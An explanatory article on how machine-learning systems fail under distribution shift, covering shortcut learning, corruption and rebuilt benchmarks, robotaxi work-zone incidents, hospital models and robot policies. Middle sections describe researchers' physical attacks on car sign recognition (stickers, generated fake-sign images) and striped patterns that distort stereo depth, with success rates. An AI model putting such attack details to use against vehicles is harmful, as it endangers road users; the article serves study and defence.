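Suppose a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, the background agrees with the label 95% of the time, with waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. A model that looks only at the background is right when the two agree and wrong when they don't. If they agree in a share *q* of the images, then

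$$\text{accuracy} = q\times 100\% + (1-q)\times 0\% = q$$

The model scores 95% on the training photographs and about 95% on any test set drawn from the same source. If the birds in the photographs it later classifies are equally likely to be over land or water, *q* is 50%, and the model does no better than random guessing.

Training can favour the background rule even when a better one is available. Suppose a rule based on the bird's shape is right 90% of the time on any background. It would stay 90% accurate in use, but it is less accurate than the background rule on the training photographs. If the two rules' errors are independent, they disagree on 14% of those photographs, and the background is right in about two-thirds of these cases. The most accurate way to combine the rules on the training photographs is therefore to follow the background every time.

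In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy when each combination of bird and background was weighted by its share of the training data, but 60.0% on its worst combination.

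This network clearly used the bird as well as the background. A model that is right on 99% of the birds with the usual background and 65% of the others would also average 97.3%. If only half the birds had the usual background, its accuracy would fall to 82%.

An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut because it contains the same coincidences as the training set. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. The network could have used shape, position or the number of white pixels, since any of the three gave the right answer on both training and test images. It used position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

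Shortcuts resemble non-robust features, since both predict the label in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues include patterns almost invisible to people among the shortcuts. An attacker can reverse such a pattern with a tiny change to the pixels, while a background used as a shortcut changes whenever someone takes the photograph somewhere else.

### Fog, blur and noise

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced one of the first standard tests of robustness to unplanned changes. Its dataset, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. They include fog, snow, motion blur, sensor noise and heavy compression. The score is an average over these corruptions, whereas robust accuracy measures the worst case. Models may not train on the corruptions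 used in the test.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. If *E* is the error rate at severity *s* under corruption *c*, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error rate on undamaged images. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clear images and 80% of foggy ones, while a newer network misclassifies 24% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, an apparent improvement, but its relative corruption error is 100% because fog adds 36 points of error to both networks.

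ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an average corruption error of 76.7%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative corruption error between the two generations of networks. The newer networks made fewer errors in fog mainly because they were more accurate overall.

### A rebuilt test set

Accuracy can fall even when the new images look just like the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, and paid online workers to select the ones that fitted each label. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On a similarly rebuilt test set for CIFAR-10, models'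 accuracy fell by between 3 and 15 points.

Researchers had tuned models against the old test sets for almost ten years, but this does not seem to explain the lower accuracy on the new images. If the models had come to suit the old images in particular, recent gains on those images should have brought little improvement on the new ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test images came with about 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new images.

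Recht and colleagues instead blame small differences in how the workers chose the images. They assembled three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool and checked the labels by hand. For one, they took the images that workers had selected most often, with an average selection rate of 93%, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. For another, they tried to match the selection rates of the original images, which gave an average of 73%, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original. Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the two sets because of a selection rule that few users of a benchmark would think to ask about.

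The new images do not seem to be harder for people. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that human accuracy was about the same on the original images and on the new ones on which models did worst.

### When accuracy before a shift predicts accuracy after it

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether this regularity holds more widely. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy afterwards. They used a probit scale, which replaces an accuracy *a* with Φ⁻¹(*a*), the function also used in the randomized smoothing formula. On many shifts the models lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation that the line explains.

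| Shift | *R*² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise | 0.44 |

Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it.

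A simple calculation explains how such a line can arise, and why an attacker would break it. Suppose the two classes are round clouds of points centred on *m* and −*m*, with noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights *w* then has an accuracy of Φ(*w*·*m* / σ‖*w*‖). Now let a shift shrink the distance between the centres by a factor α, move each centre by a distance β in some direction Δ, with opposite signs for the two classes, and multiply the noise by γ. The new accuracy satisfies

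$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{after}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{before}) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\|w\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every model. The second depends on how closely the shift lines up with each model's weights. If Δ is a random direction in *d* dimensions, the fraction at the end is typically about 1/√*d*, so the second term nearly vanishes.

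In 10,000 dimensions, with α/γ = 0.7 and β/γσ = 2, a model with 95% accuracy before a random shift has about 87.5% after it, within half a percentage point. An attacker who knows *w* can point Δ directly against it, which makes the last fraction −1 and cuts accuracy to about 20%. Two models with the same standard accuracy can therefore be equally accurate in fog but differ widely in their accuracy under attack.

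Miller and colleagues also used this theory to explain why the fit was poor for random noise. Equal noise on every pixel changes the shape of the data, because neighbouring pixels in photographs normally vary together. When they added noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, *R*² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

In other, more worrying exceptions, accuracy before a shift doesn't predict accuracy after it. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy before the shift scored between 50% (chance) and 95% after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models that do better before a shift do worse after it. Someone choosing a model by its ordinary test score needs evidence that the score predicts accuracy under the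 shift they expect.

### Does resistance to attack help with natural shifts?

Because more accurate models tend to do better after a shift anyway, a higher score on shifted images doesn't prove that a training method made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, subtract the score that the line predicts. They call the remainder effective robustness:

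$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

Here β gives the expected shifted accuracy of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in shifted accuracy from applying a method to a given model.

A method can improve effective robustness while worsening relative robustness. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNet predicts about 68.6% accuracy on the rebuilt test set for a model with 80% standard accuracy, and 57.5% for one with 70%. Suppose a defence lowers a model's standard accuracy from 80% to 70% and its accuracy on the rebuilt set from 68.6% to 60%. Its effective robustness is +2.5 points, because 60% is 2.5 points above the line's prediction for a model with 70% standard accuracy. Its relative robustness is −8.6 points, because the model classifies the new images less accurately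 than it did without the defence.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Resistance to PGD attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on the rebuilt test set (*r* = −0.05), and resistance to corruptions such as blur and noise correlated only weakly with it (*r* = 0.24). Recht and colleagues had already tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy was almost exactly what the trend for ordinary models predicted.

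Adversarial training helped with some natural changes. One test required a model to label every frame correctly in a short stretch of video whose frames looked alike to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. Their relative robustness was negative on both, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for ResNet-50 models, so the accuracy they lost outweighed the gain. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence attackers had already broken still made predictions steadier under small everyday changes.

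These cases fit the simple explanation that training on small changes helps with other small changes. The explanation fits less well for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and a relative robustness of 5.7, so its absolute accuracy was also higher. Ordinary networks rely heavily on texture, which paintings and sculptures often lack, and adversarial training may have reduced that reliance.

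### Shifting users and unfamiliar roads

Two studies from 2026 measure shift in other kinds of system. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied language models with a test framework called LENS. They took real prompts sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and divided them by date, type of user and place into 192 pairs of training and test sets. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models.

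GPT-4o then judged whether each model or one trained on prompts from the test setting gave the better answer. The similarity score in the table, MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1, and two random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 when compared with each other.

| Test prompts come from | Similarity to training prompts | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
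| Another group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Another place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate was 73%. This measures how often a model's answers were worse, not how much worse they were. A model that gives slightly worse answers every time would lose 100% of its comparisons.

The size of the shift was a poor predictor of the harm. Prompts from different user groups were the most alike, yet models lost almost as often on them as on prompts from other places. The study's design may be part of the reason. In the comparisons over time, the rival trained on all the months up to and including the test month, so both models had learned from many of the same months. In the other comparisons, the rival trained only on the target group or place. Some heavy users also repeatedly sent the same template with small variations. Seegmiller and Preum kept test prompts out of the rival's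 training data, but near-copies could still have given it an advantage.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, tested models that predict where road users will go next. They re-split about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes so that the test set held unusual ones, chosen by the number of irrelevant road users, the risk to the vehicle or the road layout. They report two scores because a model that predicts poorly on all scenes can look robust if it does little worse on the unusual ones.

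The quality score is a naive model's error divided by the tested model's error. The naive model uses only the vehicle's own past movement, not the map or other traffic. The stability score is the tested model's error on a random split of the data divided by its error on the shifted split. Both scores combine results on familiar and unfamiliar scenes across five measures of error, and higher is better. The table shows each score averaged over the three kinds of shift.

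| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable but also the least accurate, so its stability is not a good reason to choose it. In the test with irrelevant road users, its error in the final predicted position grew by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres. Wayformer's grew by 21%, but only from 2.4 to 2.9 metres.

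The naive model's first place on stability comes entirely from the road-layout test, where the unfamiliar roads were mostly straight and easy to predict. On the other two tests it averages 0.95, fourth out of five. Wayformer, MTR and SceneTransformer predicted positions much better than the naive model, but their predicted paths ran into other road users more often, which the quality score doesn't show because it is a single average.

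### Broader data

The waterbird example suggests why varied training data can remove a shortcut. The background rule is more accurate than the shape rule only while it is right for more than 90% of the training photographs. Adding one photograph with a random background for every eight originals lowers its accuracy to 90%, the same as the shape rule's. If more are added, the shape rule becomes the most accurate one on the training data.

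Real datasets contain many shortcuts at once, and the gains have been uneven. In Taori and colleagues' tests, only more varied training data gave models effective robustness on several natural shifts. But the best result on the rebuilt ImageNet test set was small, with a network that used 300 million extra images losing 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 expected from the trend line. Another network trained on the same images had slightly negative effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, extra data added as much as 29.1 points.

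More training images of the same kind are not enough to improve effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained models on smaller parts of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet gave wildlife classifiers more effective robustness than models trained from scratch, but for satellite-image classifiers it raised only accuracy. They suggest that ImageNet's many camera angles help a model classify images from a new wildlife camera, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

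Fine-tuning may also undo some of the benefit. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10's classes without further training, and these models lost less accuracy on a rebuilt test set than the line predicted. Models that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 lost as much as the line predicted. These results date from 2020 and 2021, and image models have since been trained on far larger collections, so the size of the gains may be different now.

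### Altering the training images

Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training images. For example, pasting each bird onto a random background would make the background useless as a clue. But the designer has to know which clue to make useless, and protection against one change often doesn't extend to similar changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

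Broader kinds of augmentation do better. DeepAugment, which distorts images in many ways at once, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R when combined with a second augmentation method. On the tissue slides, strong augmentation made accuracy at the new hospital much less erratic, though it still varied.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues changed the goal of training. They divided the Waterbirds images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and minimised the loss on whichever group was doing worst:

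$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, with the worst group *g* in place of the worst change to an image. A difficulty specific to this method is that a large network can memorise every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, and the new goal leaves almost nothing to improve. To prevent this, training needs either a strong penalty on large weights or early stopping.

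| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Worst-group, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Worst-group, early stopping | 93.2% | 86.0% |

With standard training, the penalty greatly lowered accuracy on the worst group. A network that can no longer fit every image fails on the rare ones first, because they hardly affect the average loss.

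The method needs a group label for every training image, so somebody must already suspect the shortcut, but the labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities in which hair colour was correlated with gender. They replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct group labels and 37.8% for standard training with the same penalty.

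Another weakness is that the makeup of the groups can change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within the rare groups of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing methods. The paper also reports that the benchmark mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, so small differences between methods on Waterbirds may mean little.

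### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When an input looks unlike its training data, a system can also decline to answer and pass the case to a person. In their survey of foundation models, Yang and colleagues treat detecting such inputs as a separate task from making the model generalise. Detection is attractive because it doesn't require the designer to predict how inputs will change.

The usefulness of a detector for unfamiliar inputs depends on how rare those inputs are. Suppose they make up 2% of the total, and the detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 160 unfamiliar ones and 490 ordinary ones. If a person reviews every flagged input, about three-quarters of those reviews are false alarms, and 40 unfamiliar inputs still get through. If the shift becomes permanent and most inputs are unfamiliar, the system sends most of them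 to a person.

Errors caused by shortcuts are hard for such a detector to catch. An image of a duck in a forest contains nothing new to a model trained on thousands of ducks and forests. Only the combination is unusual, and a model that relies on the background may classify the duck as a landbird with full confidence.

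## What failures does this cause in cars, hospitals and robots?

A classifier can mislabel an image without causing the car or hospital that uses it to fail. A car travelling at 30 mph covers the last 30 metres before a stop sign in about 2.2 seconds, and a camera that takes 20 pictures a second records about 45 in that time. If the car's software misses the sign in one picture, it can still detect it in the others. But a false detection in just one of 45 pictures of an empty roadside may be enough to make the car brake.

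Researchers carried out all the attacks on cars described here, some on their own models and some on products. No attacker is known to have caused the failures in everyday use.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known demonstration is in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign. To a person, the stickers looked much like vandalism. Like the 3D-printed turtle, the sign kept its wrong label across a range of distances and angles, including in video from a moving car.

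The researchers tested this attack on research models to which they had full access, and no car acted on the output. The classifier also had an easier task than a car's sign-recognition system, because it received a picture of a sign and only had to name it. A car must first find the sign in a whole street scene, using a model called an object detector. Later attacks targeted detectors, but few researchers tried them on production cars.

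### Thirty attempts to hide a sign from production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large test of this kind on commercial cars. They used four recent models from leading brands in the United States. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both, so there were five functions to attack.

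Researchers recreated three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They couldn't inspect the cars' own models, so they made each attack against two publicly available surrogate detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function. For each one, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park in the afternoon sun.

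The car recognised the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks' success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. An attack's reported transfer rate was also a poor guide to its success on cars. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, never worked, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, accounted for one of the two successes.

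The two averages measure slightly different things. Earlier papers mostly counted the video frames in which a detector missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to the sign in which the car failed to display it.

An average over four cars is also a poor guide to any one of them. Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign recognition of one car, which failed against two of the six versions of the attack. That car still recognised every altered speed-limit sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

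### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide and easy to fake

Wang and colleagues suspect that the attacks did so badly partly because cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that place. Ordinary tracking software usually drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it.

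To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after a single detection, whereas faking a sign only requires the attack to work once. An attack that works throughout one half of the approach and never in the other would have an average success rate of 50%, but it would always fail to hide a sign and always succeed in faking one.

For a more general version, divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If the attack works in each stretch with probability *x*, independently of the others, then

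$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = x^m \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake sign appears}) = 1-(1-x)^m$$

If there are five stretches and *x* is 50%, hiding succeeds on 3.1% of approaches and faking on 96.9%. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time in each stretch succeeds on 59% of approaches, while one that fakes a sign 10% of the time in each stretch succeeds on 41%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to the three hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. They printed the attacks, measured them outdoors at up to 30 metres, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The tests used research models, and the last column is an estimate.

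| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Success at the worst distance | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within five metres, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car that stores the signs it detects would probably have detected this one before it got close enough for FTE to work.

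The estimates are probably too low for hiding and too high for faking. Neighbouring frames show the same stickers in similar light, so an attack that works in one stretch is more likely to work in the next than the formula assumes. The estimates also depend on how quickly a car can store a sign. Wang and colleagues knew only that one second was enough, so they averaged over times from 0.05 seconds to one second.

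Memory doesn't explain all of the results on production cars either. The one car that showed no memory of signs recognised the stop sign in all six combinations, while both successful attacks were against a car that does remember signs. The detector in the car without memory may have been too different from the surrogate models for the attacks to transfer.

### Fake signs on production cars

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much more success with faking signs. The researchers used an image generator to produce pictures that resemble graffiti or advertisements but that a detector labels as a road sign. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

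In this test, researchers also attacked products, trying to make the systems of two leading car brands show a fake 5 km/h speed limit and a fake "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the picture either in front of the car or off to one side and drove past it ten times in each arrangement, clearing the car's memory between runs. A passenger watching the car's screens saw the fake sign in 97% of all runs.

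If cars remember signs, we would expect this contrast with the 6.67% success rate for hiding. But the two studies used different attacks and tested different sign functions, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of memory. SIB allows a closer comparison because it has both a hiding and a faking version. On research models that the attacker could not inspect, Wang and colleagues estimated that the hiding version would succeed on 12.4% of approaches and the faking version on 64.2%. The hiding version had looked more effective when success was counted frame by frame.

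Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought the new attack's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for pictures of genuine signs. However, only 41% thought the attack's pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many people might notice something odd.

A false speed limit on the dashboard shows that the sign-recognition system failed, but it does not show that the car would slow down. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, with fake stop signs. The simulated car stopped needlessly in all ten trials of their attack and in none of the trials of three earlier attacks. They attributed the difference mainly to the detector recognising their fake signs from 30 metres away, whereas an earlier attack worked only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to respond.

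Defences against the fake signs can make a car worse at recognising real ones. Ma and colleagues tried software that looks for suspicious patches in the camera image and removes them. The version that stopped the most attacks still let 44% succeed, and the detector found only 4% of genuine signs when using it. With another version, the detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of attacks succeeded.

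### Stripes that change the apparent distance

A car can also recognise an obstacle and misjudge how far away it is. Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side, an arrangement called stereo vision. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. If the shift is *d* pixels, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

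where *B* is the distance between the cameras and *f* is their focal length, measured in pixels. When *fB* is 300, for example, a shift of 30 pixels means that the object is 10 metres away.

To find the shift, the software compares a point in one image with candidate points in the other and chooses the best match. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains how repetition interferes with this. Let *C*(*x*, *d*) be the mismatch between point *x* in the left image and the point *d* pixels away in the right image. If a pattern repeats every *s* pixels, then for any whole number *n*

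$$C(x,d) \approx C(x,\,d+ns)$$

Several shifts therefore match about equally well. If stripes repeat every 10 pixels and the true shift is 30, shifts of 20 and 40 are also plausible. Those shifts correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres instead of 10.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests led by the computer scientist Sara Rampazzi, whose team found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous car's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team demonstrated this in simulations and with a real vehicle at a controlled test site.

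Rampazzi points out that the same errors can happen without an attacker, since fences and other regularly spaced objects also have repeating patterns. That makes this a safety problem as well as a security one. Demonstrating that such errors can happen doesn't show how common they are in ordinary driving.

Repetition alone does not always cause an error. In one *DepthVanish* example, the software estimated a distance of 7.1 metres for a small patch with a simple repeated pattern, when the true distance was 7 metres. A small patch's surroundings may help the software choose the right match. The University of Florida team found that a small pattern could still affect the estimate if an attacker placed it strategically.

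To defend against the ambiguous match, the team wrote software for conventional algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong distance. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. Rampazzi prefers this to adding more such patterns to the training data, because the weakness comes from the way the system estimates depth.

### Robotaxis and closed freeways

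Waymo's driverless robotaxis have failed in everyday use with no reported attacker. On November 5, 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

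Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and, in June, filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. It gradually resumed rides from late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department based its decision on "recurring incursions" that had continued despite corrective measures. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said that the closure near Burlingame involved no injuries or collisions.

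Waymo's overall safety record is much better than that of human drivers. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

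Both the good record and the regulator's concern can be justified, because an average over all miles can hide a serious danger in rare conditions. Imagine that one mile in 10,000 passes through a closed work zone, and that robotaxis crash there 100 times as often as human drivers do on average. This would be 406 crashes per million miles in work zones, but it would add only

$$406 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 0.04$$

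crashes per million miles to the overall rate. Waymo would still appear about three times as safe as human drivers.

The incidents near Burlingame do not appear in crash statistics, because nobody crashed. But a car that drives into a work zone endangers the people there even if it hits no one. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of closures the cars handled correctly as well as the number of incursions. Comparing the cars with people would require the same figures for human drivers, who sometimes enter closed lanes too.

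Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier results, good or bad, may not apply to the cars now on the road. A software update could fix the work-zone problem without changing the average much, or introduce a fault that takes a long time to show up in the average.

Distribution shift is one possible explanation for the incursions. Freeway closures are uncommon and vary in their layout, so the cars may have met arrangements unlike those in their training data. The cars could also have detected the closure correctly and then planned a bad route, or relied on an outdated map. The regulator's conditions for reopening the freeways require Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that they respond safely.

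### X-rays and alarms in another hospital

Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and routines, so a model that works well in one may do worse in another. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. A network could also learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helps it predict pneumonia if the disease is much more common in one hospital than another. The tests used stored images and involved no attacker.

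In a simple example of such a shortcut, two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and 30% of patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with 2% at the second. A model ignores the lungs and gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low score. In a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, drawn from the combined data, the model scores the patient with pneumonia higher 55% of the time and gives both the same score 43% of the time. If a tie counts as half a success, as is usual, the model scores 76%. Within either hospital, every pair is tied, so the model scores 50%, no better than chance.

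Miller and colleagues' tissue-slide models were similarly unreliable at a new hospital, so a hospital that buys a diagnostic model needs to test it on its own patients.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues used patient records from one hospital system to test a widely used commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No attacker was involved, but the model was considerably worse at identifying patients who would develop sepsis than its developer had reported. It missed many cases and also raised many alarms.

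Differences between the hospitals might explain part of this gap, as might different definitions of success. If a model raises an alarm after doctors have begun treatment, its prediction is correct but of little use. A hospital needs to know how many patients the alarm helps staff treat earlier, and the model's accuracy alone doesn't measure this.

An alarm can also become less useful when the model itself gets no worse. Take a hypothetical model that detects 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients:

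| Share of patients with sepsis | Correct alarms per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |

This is an example of label shift. In the second hospital, six out of seven alarms are false. If staff start to ignore the alarms, the system may fail even for patients the model identifies correctly.

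In hospitals, an attacker might be someone who profits from a wrong diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues argued this in 2019, pointing to incentives in billing and insurance. For example, if an insurer uses a model to decide whether a scan justifies an operation, a clinic that earns money from the operation has a reason to alter the scan. This is an argument about motives, not a report of a real attack. The clinic could alter the digital file directly, which is easier than making stickers that work on a road sign.

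### Robots in rearranged scenes

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a laboratory test of how well robots perform when familiar tasks change, with no attacker involved. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows instructions such as "Pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket". A model called a policy controls the arm by turning camera images and the instruction into movements.

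Several policies scored almost perfectly on the original tasks but behaved oddly after small changes. When the researchers removed the target object, policies still made grasping movements. When the researchers moved the object, policies still reached for where it had usually been during training. Policies also made nearly the same movements when meaningless text replaced the instruction. This looks like shortcut learning, although the researchers caution that these examples don't establish memorisation as the cause.

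The researchers then tested 17 policies on eight tasks under 42 types of change. Twenty-two were static changes, set before the robot began, such as a different camera position or a rearranged scene. The other 20 happened while the robot was working, such as an object moving or a camera failing. The researchers checked the altered tasks by hand over six rounds to make sure they were still possible.

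Success rates on the unaltered tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. They fell to between 33.9% and 71.2% under static changes, and to between 35.3% and 81.8% under changes during the task. The table shows the five policies that did best on the unaltered tasks, followed by the two that did worst.

| Policy | Unaltered tasks | Static changes | Changes during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
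| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

The weakest policies on the unaltered tasks were also the weakest after a change, much as with image classifiers. The five best policies score within 1.4 points of one another on the unaltered tasks, but they differ by about 15 points under static changes and 17 under changes during the task. Their original scores are therefore of very little use in choosing among them.

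These figures count completed tasks, so they already include errors that build up and errors that the robot corrects. A small loss of reliability at each stage can cause a large drop in the final score. If a task has five stages and the robot completes each one 99% of the time, it finishes 95% of its attempts. If the rate per stage falls to 93%, it finishes only 70%. As with hiding a sign, one failure spoils the whole attempt. A robot that notices a failed grasp and tries again can do better than these rates.

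Averaging results over many kinds of change hides some near-total failures. Under one static change to how the robot carries out its actions, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, while X-VLA succeeded 71.7% of the time and LingBot-VA 86.7%. Rewording the instruction did much less harm, and most policies still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

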